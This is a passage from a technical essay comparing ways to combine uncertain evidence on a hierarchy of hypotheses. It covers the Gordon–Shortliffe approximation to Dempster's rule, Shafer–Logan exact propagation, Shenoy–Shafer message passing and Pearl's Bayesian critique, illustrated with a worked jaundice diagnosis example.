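| HCO | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.273 | 0.082 |
| {C, O, G, P} | | | | 0.127 |
| Θ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.182 | 0.055 |

The masses before rescaling add up to 0.44, as they do under the exact rule. The method moves the 0.191 that Dempster's rule puts on {C, O} up to HCO, and the 0.127 on {C, O, G, P} up to Θ.

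Both methods give a belief of 0.545 in hepatitis and 0.818 in the liver group. They agree on the sets in the tree whenever the evidence opposes only one set. The Gordon–Shortliffe method moves mass up to the smallest set in the tree that contains it, so the mass still counts toward belief in every set in the tree that it should.

### When elimination fails

The agreement can fail once the evidence opposes two sets. Suppose the evidence supports HCO at 0.6 and opposes hepatitis and cirrhosis at 0.7 each. A physician would begin to suspect oral contraceptives, the only other cause inside the liver. Dempster's rule gives {O} a mass of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294.

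The approximation starts with 0.6 on HCO and 0.4 on Θ. The evidence against hepatitis should move part of the 0.6 to {C, O}, but that set is not in the tree, so all of it stays on HCO. The program then considers cirrhosis with no record that hepatitis has become unlikely, and the 0.6 stays where it was again. The results differ as follows:

| Hypothesis | Belief interval under Dempster's rule | Belief under the approximation |
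|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 to 0.30 | 0 |
| Cirrhosis | 0 to 0.30 | 0 |
| Oral contraceptives | 0.294 to 1 | 0 |
| Inside the liver (HCO) | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Outside the liver (GP) | 0 to 0.40 | 0 |

The two findings against hepatitis and cirrhosis don't change the masses in the approximation, and wouldn't even if the physician had ruled out both diseases with certainty. In that case, Dempster's rule would put the whole 0.6 on oral contraceptives, but the approximation would still put it on HCO.

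So far the approximation has only been too vague, since the answer probably does lie in HCO. The approximation can also favor the wrong branch. Suppose the evidence supports HCO at 0.6 but opposes each of its three members at 0.9, so that the support for HCO looks mistaken. Dempster's rule gives HCO a belief of 0.29 and the causes outside the liver a belief of 0.52. The approximation gives HCO 0.60 and the causes outside the liver 0. The difference would matter to a physician, because a blockage outside the liver may need surgery.

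The approximation handles mass on a two-member set correctly, because removing one member leaves a single candidate, and single candidates are always in the tree. Evidence against gallstones, for example, correctly moves mass from GP to pancreatic cancer. Mass on Θ, however, can stay there when it should move to a smaller set. If the only evidence opposes gallstones and pancreatic cancer at 0.7 each, Dempster's rule gives the causes inside the liver a belief of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The approximation gives them 0, because neither {H, C, O, P} nor {H, C, O, G} is in the tree. MYCIN's families of bacteria often had more than two members, so mass on a family could have failed to move in the same way.

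An expert could repair the jaundice example by adding {C, O} to the tree as a child of HCO. The evidence against hepatitis would then move 0.42 to {C, O}, and of that 0.42, the evidence against cirrhosis would move 0.294 to oral contraceptives, as Dempster's rule does. But a tree that contains {C, O} cannot also contain {H, O} or {H, C}, so the expert would have to guess in advance which disease the evidence will exclude. The repair also works only if the program processes the evidence against hepatitis before the evidence against cirrhosis.

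### Lost intervals and the order of the evidence

The approximation also removes the belief interval, which was one of the main reasons to use the theory. After the third stage, all the mass is on sets in the tree, and none remains on complements such as {C, O, G, P}. In the first example, Dempster's rule gives hepatitis an interval of 0.545 to 0.682, which keeps a weight of 0.318 against it. In the approximation, every set that holds mass contains hepatitis, so its plausibility is 1. A physician would see the same upper limit for a disease with strong evidence against it as for one with none.

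Cleckner concluded that an analyst who uses the method can compare hypotheses only by their beliefs. Beliefs are enough to rank hypotheses, but they do not distinguish a hypothesis with little evidence from one with much evidence both for and against it. Gordon and Shortliffe had criticized CFs for the same failing.

The result can also depend on the order in which the program processes the opposed sets. Cleckner reports that Gordon and Shortliffe had identified an arrangement of a set and its parent that causes this. This arrangement occurs in the jaundice tree, because Θ divides into two sets and one of them, GP, divides into two again.

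Suppose the only evidence is against HCO at 0.7 and against gallstones at 0.7. If the program takes HCO first, 0.7 of the mass moves from Θ to GP. The evidence against gallstones then moves 0.49 from GP to pancreatic cancer, the same amount as under Dempster's rule. If the program takes gallstones first, the complement of gallstones is {H, C, O, P}, which is not in the tree, so all the mass stays on Θ. The evidence against HCO then moves 0.7 to GP, and pancreatic cancer gets nothing.

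A builder can prevent this by making the program work from the top of the tree down. The program must then keep the pooled totals from the first stage and repeat the later stages whenever a new finding arrives, because a running result would depend on the order of the findings. Repeating them takes little time. In the jaundice example, the builder could also record evidence against HCO as support for its complement, GP, so the second stage would handle that evidence exactly. This works only at the top of a tree, because the complement of a lower set is not in the tree.

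### What the numbers mean

The method takes its strengths of support from MYCIN's CFs. Yen, in *A Reasoning Model Based on an Extended Dempster-Shafer Theory*, objected that Gordon and Shortliffe had treated a CF as a mass "without formal justification". In Yen's view, this means that belief and plausibility no longer bound a probability, and that nobody can check whether Dempster's rule applies. The rule requires independent sources, and you cannot tell from a CF which source might be unreliable or how often.

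The meaning of the number changes the result. Suppose an expert gives a finding a strength of 0.6 for gallstones, and a second finding has the same strength. Three readings are possible:

| What 0.6 means | Belief in gallstones after both findings |
|---|---|
| A mass of 0.6 on gallstones, with 0.4 on Θ | 0.84 |
| A probability of 0.6 after the finding, combined by Dempster's rule | 0.69 |
| A probability of 0.6 after the finding, combined by Bayes' theorem from a prior of 0.2 | 0.90 |

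Gordon and Shortliffe use the first reading. In the second, each finding assigns 0.6 to gallstones and the other 0.4 to the remaining causes. Dempster's rule then gives gallstones (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69. Each 0.6 already includes the low prior of 0.2, so the rule counts the prior twice. The third reading counts it once and assumes that the findings are independent given gallstones and given their absence.

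Yen's remedy was to divide each mass by the prior probability of its set before using Dempster's rule, then multiply by the priors again at the end. For gallstones this gives 0.90, which agrees with Bayes' theorem, but it requires the priors that MYCIN's builders had tried to do without.

Yen's criticism applies to the input, so it would hold even if the combination were exact. It is less serious if the expert understands the number as a degree of support that leaves the remaining belief uncommitted, as the expert behind the streptococcus rule perhaps did.

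The 1985 paper reported no implementation, so it had no consultations to show how often the approximation would mislead a physician. Cleckner programmed the method that year and found that it had room for about 500 candidates, half as many as Barnett's. The program was written to measure time and memory, and it did not test the quality of the conclusions. By 1986 Yen considered the approximation unnecessary, because Shafer and Roger Logan had found an efficient way to apply Dempster's rule exactly on a tree.

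## Exact combination on a tree

Shafer and Logan described their method in a working paper in 1985, the year of Gordon and Shortliffe's article, and published it in 1987 as *Implementing Dempster's Rule for Hierarchical Evidence*. Like the Gordon–Shortliffe method, it takes evidence for or against any set in the tree. It gives exactly the beliefs that Dempster's rule gives, and the work still grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Wilson also solved the problem exactly in 1987, according to *A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief* (2013, first published in the early 1990s).

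Shafer and Logan tested the approximation before replacing it. It was usually very good when they drew the strengths of the evidence at random, but a bad case was easy to construct. For example, a tree might have one group of two diseases and a third disease outside it, with evidence that supports the group at 0.8 but opposes each of its members at 0.99. Dempster's rule gives the third disease a belief of 0.91, while the approximation gives it 0 and leaves about 0.93 of the mass on Θ. Such strong contradictions in the evidence are probably uncommon.

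### Why two numbers per set are enough

Evidence against several sets can put mass on many subsets of Θ, but on a tree most of this detail matters only locally. In the jaundice tree, evidence for hepatitis supports {H}, which lies inside HCO, and evidence against hepatitis supports {C, O, G, P}, which contains both causes outside the liver. The same pattern holds for cirrhosis and oral contraceptives. However many of these sets a program intersects, the result either lies inside HCO or contains all of GP.

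This evidence therefore cannot help distinguish gallstones from pancreatic cancer. It affects them only by making the whole liver group more or less believable, and a program can record that effect in two numbers, the belief for HCO and the belief against it. Likewise, evidence about gallstones or pancreatic cancer affects hepatitis only through the belief for and against HCO.

### Up the tree and back down

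Each set in the tree has a pair of numbers, s for the support and t for the opposition. The program needs two formulas. One combines two pairs that concern the same set:

K = 1 / (1 − s₁t₂ − t₁s₂)

s = 1 − K(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

t = 1 − K(1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)

The other takes a list of rival sets, no two of which share a member, and is a form of Barnett's shortcut:

K = 1 / (1 + the sum of sᵢ / (1 − sᵢ))

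belief that the answer is in one of the sets = 1 − K

belief that the answer is in none of them = K × the product of tᵢ / (1 − sᵢ)

The calculation has three stages. This version comes from Shenoy and Shafer's *Propagating Belief Functions with Local Computations* (1986), and its downward pass is a little simpler than the one in the 1987 article.

1. **Up.** Starting at the bottom, the program applies the list formula to the children of each set. Belief that the answer is one of the children counts for the parent, and belief that it is none of them counts against the parent. The program then combines this pair with the parent's own evidence and moves up a level.
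2. **Down.** Starting at the top, the program applies the list formula to the rivals of each set. These are its siblings and, below the first level, one more rival that stands for everything outside the parent. The support for this extra rival is the belief against the parent, and the opposition to it is the belief for the parent. Here, belief that the answer is one of the rivals counts against the set, and belief that it is none of them counts for it.
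3. **Total.** For each set, the program combines the pair that came up from its children, the pair from its own evidence and the pair that came down from the rest of the tree.

In the downward pass, the parent's pair leaves out any evidence that came up from its children. Otherwise evidence about hepatitis would go up to HCO, come back down to hepatitis and be counted twice.

The elimination case shows how this works. The evidence supports HCO at 0.6 and opposes hepatitis and cirrhosis at 0.7 each. On the way up, no child of HCO has any support, and nothing opposes oral contraceptives, so the product is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0 = 0 and the children have no effect on HCO. On the way down, oral contraceptives have three rivals: hepatitis, opposed at 0.7, cirrhosis, opposed at 0.7, and everything outside the liver, opposed at 0.6 because the belief for HCO is 0.6. None of the three has any support, so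 K is 1, and the belief that the answer is none of them is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.294

This is the belief that Dempster's rule gives and the Gordon–Shortliffe method loses. The whole tree comes out as follows, with each pair written as support and opposition:

| Set | From its children | Its own evidence | From the rest of the tree | Belief interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCO | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.60 to 1 |
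| Hepatitis | none | 0, 0.7 | 0, 0 | 0 to 0.30 |
| Cirrhosis | none | 0, 0.7 | 0, 0 | 0 to 0.30 |
| Oral contraceptives | none | none | 0.294, 0 | 0.294 to 1 |
| GP | 0, 0 | none | 0, 0.6 | 0 to 0.40 |
| Gallstones, pancreatic cancer | none | none | 0, 0.6 | 0 to 0.40 |

The upward pass matters more when the evidence counts against every member of a group. If the evidence opposes all three liver causes at 0.9 and supports HCO at 0.6, the upward pass combines the three into an opposition to HCO of 0.9³ = 0.729. Combining this with the 0.6 gives HCO a belief of 0.29 and a belief against it of 0.52. On the way down, the 0.52 becomes support for GP, so the program now ranks a cause outside the liver above one inside it, as Dempster's rule does.

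### What comes out, and how fast

The program calculates belief for and against every set in the tree, which gives the complete belief interval that the Gordon–Shortliffe method could not provide. It can also calculate belief in some sets outside the tree: any combination of siblings, with or without everything outside their parent. In the elimination case, {C, O} gets a belief of 0.42. Shafer and Logan wanted such results because evidence that narrows the possibilities to two diseases should prompt a physician to look for a finding that separates them, even if the two have no common name. The method does not give belief in sets that pick members from different families, such as {cirrhosis, gallstones}.

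The formulas divide by 1 − s, so they assume that no evidence is completely certain.

The work for each family, meaning a parent and its children, depends only on the number of children. Shafer and Logan counted the operations in a Lisp program on trees with up to five children per parent and up to 30,000 families. A family with f children took about 158 + 44f operations, a formula that explained 99.8% of the variation. By this formula, the jaundice tree takes about 780 operations. A tree that divides 20 organisms in two at every step has 19 families and takes about 4,700 operations, compared with up to a trillion multiplications for the full rule. The approximation took fewer operations than the exact method, but never less than half as many in their tests, so it offered little further saving.

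Most of the reduction in computation comes from working on one family at a time. Barnett's shortcut helps only when a family has many children. With two or three children per family, a program could apply Dempster's rule in full within each family.

A program can save more work by going down only into sets with belief above 0.5. Two sets with no common member cannot both exceed 0.5, so the program follows a single path. In the elimination case it would enter HCO, find no member above 0.5, and stop. Stopping there is reasonable if one treatment suits the whole group, but a physician who sees only this path would not learn that oral contraceptives have become the leading candidate.

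### Evidence that does not fit a tree

The exact method, like the approximation, depends on the hypotheses forming a tree. When evidence can support arbitrary sets of hypotheses, combining it by Dempster's rule is #P-complete, a result Orponen and Provan each published in 1990. #P-complete problems are counting problems for which nobody expects a fast general algorithm.

*A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief* estimates the beliefs by simulation. For each piece of evidence, the program picks one of its sets at random, with probabilities equal to the masses, and intersects the sets it has picked. It discards the trial if the intersection is empty. The share of the remaining trials in which the intersection lies inside a hypothesis estimates the belief in that hypothesis. A large frame does not make this much slower. The main obstacle is conflict, because the program discards a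 share κ of its trials. With the reports of Zadeh's two doctors, it would keep about one trial in 10,000.

Another response is to use whatever tree structure the evidence has. *Using hierarchies to efficiently combine evidence with Dempster's rule of combination* (Pinto Prieto and de Haan, 2022) shows that a program can quickly check whether a collection of evidence forms a hierarchy. If it does, Shafer and Logan's algorithm applies. If not, the program can drop some of the evidence or keep all of it and do more computation. Cleckner's analyst would face this choice with evidence for "sector 1 or 2" and for "sector 2 or 3".

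Choosing which evidence to drop is the vertex cover problem from graph theory. Each piece of evidence is a point, a line joins any two that overlap without either containing the other, and the program must remove enough points to leave no lines. To avoid losing information, the program can instead merge overlapping sets, here into "sector 1, 2 or 3", apply the full rule inside the merged set, and use the tree method everywhere else. Computation then grows exponentially only with the size of the largest merged set. This works well if a few sets overlap in one part of the tree, but a chain of overlaps can merge nearly everything, in which case the method saves no computation.

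### Trees of linked questions

Shenoy and Shafer generalized the method from a tree of sets to a tree of questions, each with its own small frame of answers. The jaundice tree becomes three questions:

- Is the cause inside or outside the liver?
- Which liver cause is it, if it is one? (H, C, O or "outside")
- Which outside cause is it, if it is one? (G, P or "inside")

The tree links the first question to each of the others. Such a tree is valid if, once a question is answered, the answers on one side of it do not rule out any answers still possible on the other side. Shafer, Shenoy and Mellouli (1987), in *Propagating Belief Functions in Qualitative Markov Trees*, call this qualitative conditional independence, because it concerns only which combinations are possible, not how probable they are. In their example, if Bill would never wear a red rose on a blue shirt, the colors of his rose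 and shirt are not independent, because seeing a red rose rules out a blue shirt.

Neighboring questions exchange messages, each of which is a mass assignment. To send a message to question j, question i combines its own evidence with the messages from all its other neighbors and translates the result into the answers of question j:

message from i to j = (evidence at i ⊕ messages to i from every neighbor except j), translated to j

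result at i = evidence at i ⊕ messages to i from every neighbor

Here ⊕ stands for Dempster's rule. Translation replaces each set of answers with the smallest set of answers to the new question that covers it. For example, mass on {C, O} becomes mass on "inside the liver". As in the tree of sets, leaving out neighbor j keeps j's evidence from returning to j.

*Propagation of Belief Functions*, a 1986 paper (Shenoy, Shafer and Mellouli, 2013), shows that two if-then rules are enough to program the scheme, one for each formula. With n questions, the rules fire 3n − 2 times, once in each direction along every link and once for each question's result. The jaundice tree needs seven firings. Separate processors could handle the questions in parallel. Evidence could arrive at any time, because a new finding only sets off a new round of messages.

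This version accepts more kinds of evidence. A single finding might put 0.5 on {H, C}, 0.2 on {O, G, P} and the rest on Θ, and the program would enter it at the second question. However, Barnett's shortcut no longer applies, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of answers to each question, though still only in proportion to the number of questions.

Shenoy and Shafer credit the idea of local messages to Pearl, whose method for updating probabilities on a tree of causes and effects is a special case of theirs. Each link in Pearl's trees has a table of probabilities. A belief-function link can be less specific. For example, it can give gallstones 0.8 support for widened ducts and leave the rest uncommitted. Shenoy and Shafer saw this as a compromise between rules, which have too little structure to combine evidence properly, and Bayesian models, which often require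 more numbers than are available.

Real problems often contain loops, which a program must remove by merging questions until a tree remains. Merging adds much more computation for belief functions than for probabilities. Two questions with four answers each merge into one with 16 answers. A probability distribution over those answers needs 16 numbers, but a belief function can need 65,535, one for each nonempty set of answers. The extra computation can sometimes be avoided. According to Shafer and Logan, Augustine Kong's 1986 dissertation extended their algorithm to patients with more than one disease without losing its efficiency. Someone also has to build the tree, and Shenoy and Shafer thought that wide use would depend on interactive programs that help people turn their judgments of independence into a tree.

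### Programs that used belief functions

Few expert systems adopted Dempster-Shafer theory, and the published ones were prototypes. *GERTIS* applied a reasoning model based on the theory to diagnosis over a hierarchy of hypotheses. Its article claims that the approach is feasible, though a feasible program can still give poor diagnoses. The article also suggests that such a program could explain its conclusions better by using the structure of the hierarchy and the intended effect of each rule.

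*Using the Dempster Shafer Scheme in a Diagnostic Expert System Shell* (Biswas and Anand, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, describes a shell like EMYCIN, meaning an expert system without its rules. Biswas and Anand had already used Dempster-Shafer theory in OASES, a system that found faults in production processes.

The shell calculated masses from experts' ratings. An expert rated each conclusion of a rule from 1 to 10, then rated the relevance of the evidence on the same scale. In one OASES rule, a good balance between the speed and size of the machinery points to materials management or the workforce (9) and to capacity planning or process design (3), with a relevance of 8. Because the relevance is 8 out of 10, the shell leaves 0.2 on Θ and divides the other 0.8 in the ratio 9 to 3, which gives masses of 0.6 and 0.2. This is easy for the expert, but the shell's formula, rather than the expert,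 determines what the ratings mean as degrees of support.

A second example concerns the site of a hydrocarbon play, an area that may hold oil or gas. The site may lie on the ocean margin, on the continental shelf or in the craton, the old interior of a continent. The user reports that the site is less than 200 miles from the margin, and a rule then supports {margin, shelf} at 0.8:

| Set | Mass before the answer | Mass after |
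|---|---|---|
| {margin, shelf} | 0.45 | 0.576 |
| {margin} | 0.25 | 0.272 |
| {shelf} | 0.10 | 0.109 |
| {craton} | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| Θ | 0.10 | 0.022 |

The answer nearly eliminated the craton but did not distinguish the margin from the shelf, so most of the belief mass stayed on the pair. The shell then selected a question to test the margin, its leading hypothesis.

The shell used a separate frame for each intermediate conclusion and applied the full rule within it. It passed a conclusion on to the next level only when the belief met a test the system's designer had set. In the hydrocarbon example, one answer gave a belief of 0.7 that the beds of rock deepen toward the sea, and the shell kept asking questions until the belief reached 0.96. Biswas and Anand acknowledge that this wastes information, since the program ignores everything it has learned at the lower level when it chooses its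 questions. They illustrate the shell with this consultation and report no comparison with human experts. The shell also kept MYCIN's rule of taking the minimum for conditions joined by "and", including the rule's hidden assumption about overlap.

### What a rule leaves open

Because the shell waited for near certainty, it did not have to determine how much an uncertain premise should contribute. Black and Laskey (2013) show in *Hierarchical Evidence and Belief Functions*, a paper from 1988, that the rules alone do not settle this. Their example is whether their company will pay for a trip to a workshop. Their belief that the company will pay is 0.8 if the workshop accepts their paper and 0.5 if it rejects the paper, with the rest uncommitted in both cases. They assign a belief of 0.3 to acceptance and 0.2 to rejection, and leave the other 0.5 uncommitted.

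The mass of 0.3 contributes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the mass of 0.2 contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The uncommitted 0.5 supports payment only if both rules are sound, because only then does the company pay whatever happens to the paper. The rules state how often each of them is sound, but not how often both are:

| Assumption about the two rules | Probability that both are sound | Belief that the company will pay |
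|---|---|---|
| They tend to be sound together | 0.5 | 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.59 |
| They are independent | 0.4 | 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.54 |
| They tend not to be sound together | 0.3 | 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.49 |

An author can therefore change the answer by rewording the rules. Suppose one rule supports payment at 0.5 whether or not the workshop accepts the paper, and another supports it at 0.6 if the workshop accepts. Together they give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 after an acceptance and 0.5 after a rejection, as the original pair does. But a program that treats each rule as an independent source gets 0.59 from this version and 0.54 from the original.

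Black and Laskey prefer 0.59. They argue that if belief in payment is at least 0.5 after either decision, it should be at least 0.5 before the decision. With no evidence about the paper, treating the rules as independent gives only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. But their preferred assumption works only if the sets that each rule supports are nested. Otherwise the expert must assign masses to combinations of premise and conclusion, which loses the simplicity of rules. They also doubt that they understand what it means for two such rules to be independent.

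The objection applies to trees of questions with uncertain links. It does not affect Shafer and Logan's tree, where the links are matters of definition. Hepatitis is by definition a cause inside the liver, so no expert has to judge the strength of that link. Even where links are uncertain, the objection concerns only the uncommitted part of the belief in the premise. If 0.6 of the belief had been on acceptance and 0.4 on rejection, leaving none uncommitted, all three assumptions would give 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. This is why Shenoy and Shafer could say that the choice of assumption does not matter when their scheme reproduces Pearl's, in which every premise has a full probability distribution.

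## Bayesian updating on a tree and the dispute over ignorance

Pearl answered Gordon and Shortliffe in *On evidential reasoning in a hierarchy of hypotheses* (1986), published in *Artificial Intelligence*, where their method had appeared a year earlier. Gordon and Shortliffe had turned to belief functions so that an expert could support a group of hypotheses without dividing the support among its members. Pearl's method also lets the expert assess only the group. It then uses Bayes' theorem to divide the support among the members according to their prior probabilities.

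### One likelihood ratio for a group

Suppose a finding supports the causes inside the liver but does not help distinguish hepatitis, cirrhosis and oral contraceptives. Pearl takes this to mean that the finding is equally probable under each of the three. It is also equally probable, at some lower level, under gallstones and pancreatic cancer. A single likelihood ratio λ for the group then describes the finding completely. For a group S and a candidate h:

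new P(h) = K × λ × P(h) if h is in S

new P(h) = K × P(h) if h is not in S

K = 1 / (λ × P(S) + 1 − P(S))

The probability of each cause in the group grows by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Further findings can be combined by multiplication in the same way if they are independent given each cause.

The elimination case, which the Gordon–Shortliffe approximation got wrong, is a good test of Bayesian updating. The evidence supports HCO at 0.6 and opposes hepatitis and cirrhosis at 0.7 each. Heckerman's conversion of certainty factors (CFs) turns these strengths into likelihood ratios of 2.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Bayesian updating also needs priors, and the ones in this table are illustrative.

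| Cause | Prior | After the support for HCO | After the evidence against hepatitis | After the evidence against cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Oral contraceptives | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gallstones | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Inside the liver (HCO) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

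Oral contraceptives start as the least likely cause and end tied with gallstones as the most likely. The probability of the liver group ends almost unchanged, because the evidence against two of its members cancels the support for the group.

The order of the findings makes no difference, and a program can withdraw a finding by dividing by its λ. It can also use evidence about sets that are not in the tree, such as {cirrhosis, gallstones}, since it needs only a list of the candidates to multiply. If the evidence opposes each of the three liver causes at 0.9 and still supports the group at 0.6, the probability of a liver cause falls to 0.27. Dempster's rule also favors a cause outside the liver in that case.

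### The same update, one family at a time

Multiplying five probabilities is trivial, but with thousands of candidates it helps to touch only part of the tree. Each set can store its share of its parent's probability. With the priors above, HCO has 0.60 of the whole, and hepatitis has half of HCO. When evidence with ratio λ arrives at a set whose share is s, two calculations follow:

new share = λs / (λs + 1 − s)

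ratio sent to the parent = λs + 1 − s

The program divides the shares of the set's siblings by λs + 1 − s, so the family's shares still add up to 1. It then treats the ratio passed to the parent as evidence about the parent, and repeats the process up to the top. The shares below the original set don't change, because its members keep their proportions. The program calculates the probability of any set by multiplying the shares on the path from the top to that set.

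Hepatitis has a share of 0.5 within HCO, and the evidence against it has a λ of 0.3, so it sends HCO a ratio of 0.65. The evidence against cirrhosis then sends 0.64, because cirrhosis now has a larger share of the group. The product of the two ratios is 0.417, and multiplying it by the group's own support of 2.5 gives 1.04. This raises the probability of HCO from 0.60 to 0.61. The share of oral contraceptives within the group has risen from a sixth to 0.40, so their probability is 0.40 × 0.61 = 0.24, as before.

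Pearl's 1982 method for trees of causes and effects passes local messages that keep evidence from above separate from evidence from below. Otherwise a hypothesis could make a symptom more expected, and the symptom could in turn make the hypothesis more probable, in an endless loop. In a tree of sets, one share per set replaces the table of probabilities on each link.

### Does the split claim too much?

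In the first step of the table, the support for HCO raised the probability of hepatitis from 0.30 to 0.39, although the finding had no special bearing on hepatitis. Gordon and Shortliffe objected that dividing support this way goes beyond the evidence. Under Dempster's rule, the same finding leaves the belief interval of hepatitis at 0 to 1. Yen similarly complained that Pearl's single probabilities are more precise than anyone's knowledge and do not show how far the true values might vary.

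Pearl's method has a good answer to part of this. The finding left the ratio of hepatitis to cirrhosis at three to two, so any precision in the result came from the priors. Someone who accepts those priors and agrees that the finding is equally probable under all three causes must accept the result.

"The finding does not distinguish the members" can also mean that the expert does not know how common the finding is in each disease. Suppose a hospital has recorded only that a certain blood result is 2.5 times as common in patients with liver causes as in the rest. The result might be equally common in all three liver diseases, or hepatitis might be the only one of them in which it occurs. With the priors above, the probability of hepatitis after a positive result could then be anything from 0 to 0.79. Pearl's 0.39 assumes the result is equally common in all three. I think this is the crux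 of the dispute, since Gordon and Shortliffe wanted a notation for not knowing, and Pearl's reading treats the expert's silence as a claim that the frequencies are equal.

The priors raise the same difficulty. Kyburg, in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, points out that a single number does not show whether it comes from a wild guess or long experience. Kyburg proposes keeping a set of probability distributions and applying Bayes' theorem to each. If the prior probability of oral contraceptives could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20, with the other four causes in their old proportions, the posterior after the three findings is between 0.13 and 0.42. This range reflects the doubt about the prior, and the method stays within probability theory.

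Kyburg also proved that updating by Dempster's rule never gives a wider interval than updating the corresponding set of distributions, and sometimes gives a narrower one. The extra precision comes from the rule, so the rule cannot be just a more honest way to represent ignorance.

### Provable or true

Pearl's broader criticism, in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), concerns what a belief function measures. He interprets Bel(A) as the probability that the available evidence is enough to prove A, so the plausibility of A is the probability that the evidence does not disprove it.

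In the elimination case, the belief of 0.294 in oral contraceptives is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, the probability that all three findings are sound and so leave no other cause. If any finding is unsound, oral contraceptives may still be the cause, but the evidence no longer proves it, so the probability of an unsound finding adds nothing to the belief.

Pearl's method gives oral contraceptives a probability of 0.24, which is below 0.294, although one would expect a hypothesis to be at least as likely to be true as to be provable. The priors explain the gap. All three findings can be sound only if the cause is oral contraceptives, which had a prior of 0.10, so the prior is a reason to doubt that all three are sound. Including the priors lowers the probability that all three are sound to 0.07, which is below 0.24. A belief interval of 0.294 to 1 that ignores the priors therefore does not bound the answer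 of someone who has them.

Some questions are about provability. Pearl (1999), in *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, quotes a school timetable example from his 1988 book. One teacher reports an 80% chance of being unable to work on Mondays and Thursdays. Another, who dislikes Tuesday evenings, asks how likely it is that the timetable will force her to teach then. She plans to argue her way out of it if any other arrangement exists, so she needs the probability that no other arrangement exists, which is a belief. The chance that she could teach mathematics is a plausibility.

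In diagnosis, by contrast, an engineer with a broken circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, and has little use for the probability that the evidence proves it faulty. Pearl saw this as part of a general problem with Dempster's rule. The rule discards contradictory combinations of evidence and rescales the rest, which makes sense in diagnosis, because the patient has some disease and the sound findings must be consistent with it. In planning, a contradiction can mean that no timetable works, and the planner cannot assume that away. So the probability of proof is useful in planning, where rescaling is unjustified, but of little use in diagnosis, where rescaling is justified. The only case he found where the probability is useful and rescaling is justified is retrospective, such as asking years later whether a builder had been forced into a decision.

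### Beliefs that rise whatever the answer

If a person's belief in a hypothesis would be 1/2 after either answer to a yes-or-no question, it should be 1/2 before the answer. Pearl calls this the sandwich principle, and belief functions can violate it.

In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter guesses which by tossing a coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the filling is. But his belief in winning is 0, since neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If he learns the filling, his belief becomes 1/2, whether it is ham or turkey. A person who acted on such beliefs would pay to learn the filling, although it doesn't affect the chance of winning.

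The Three Prisoners puzzle produces a similar effect. One of three prisoners will be executed, each with probability 1/3. Prisoner 1 asks a guard to name one of the others who will go free, and the guard names prisoner 2. If prisoner 3 is the victim, the guard had no choice. If prisoner 1 is the victim, the guard could have named either, and nobody knows how he would choose. Depending on his habits, the probability that prisoner 1 will die is anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and it is still 1/3 if he picks at random. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 for both belief and plausibility, and would have done the same if the guard had named prisoner 3. The result no longer reflects the ignorance about how the guard chooses, although nobody has learned anything about him.

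Supporters of belief functions answered this in different ways. According to Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Smets accepts the 1/2, while Shafer and the SRI researchers Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat hold, for different reasons, that Dempster's rule does not apply to the puzzle. Pearl replied by imagining a thousand guards who know nothing of one another and all name prisoner 2. Almost anyone would then suspect that prisoner 3 is the victim and that the guards could not name him. But the belief-function analysis that gives 1/2 for one guard still gives 1/2 for a thousand.

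Black and Laskey showed the same fault in if-then rules with an example about a trip to a workshop, and Pearl found it in the jaundice example too. If hepatitis leads to a complication with a strength of 0.6 and cirrhosis with 0.5, and the patient certainly has one of the two, the usual way of writing rules as belief functions gives the complication a belief of only 0.30, the product of the two strengths. Splitting a disease into subtypes makes this worse, since each new rule multiplies the belief by another factor below 1. In Pearl's example about religious dietary laws, replacing one rule with four more detailed ones lowers the belief from 0.63 to 0.06.

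Pearl exempted strict hierarchies, such as the jaundice tree, from this last criticism, but his objection to measuring provability in a diagnosis still applies to them.

### Keeping belief functions for the evidence

Pearl did see a use for belief functions in recording what an expert says. An expert who is "only 20% sure" of a diagnosis still expects the listener to believe it a little more than before. Treating the 0.2 as a probability could lower the listener's belief, whereas treating it as a mass raises it. Pearl suggested converting support of strength p to a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − p), which is how Heckerman interpreted a positive CF, and then applying Bayes' theorem.

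The conversion also works for combined evidence. In the elimination case, Dempster's rule leaves mass on eight sets, but Bayes' theorem needs only the plausibilities of the five causes. These are 0.30 each for hepatitis and cirrhosis, 1 for oral contraceptives, and 0.40 each for gallstones and pancreatic cancer. Multiplying them by the priors and rescaling gives the last column of the table, with oral contraceptives at 0.24. The two methods therefore agree on this evidence once both have the priors. Pearl asked what purpose the eight masses served if the five plausibilities led to the same decision.

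Smets answered that a program can keep the masses while it gathers evidence and, when it has to act, convert them to probabilities by dividing each mass equally among the members of its set. In the elimination case, this gives oral contraceptives a probability of 0.55. But Gordon and Shortliffe had objected to equal division, and here the result is more than twice the probability obtained from the priors. Equal division may be the best option for someone who knows nothing about how common the five causes are, but someone who knows that few patients take oral contraceptives certainly has a better one.

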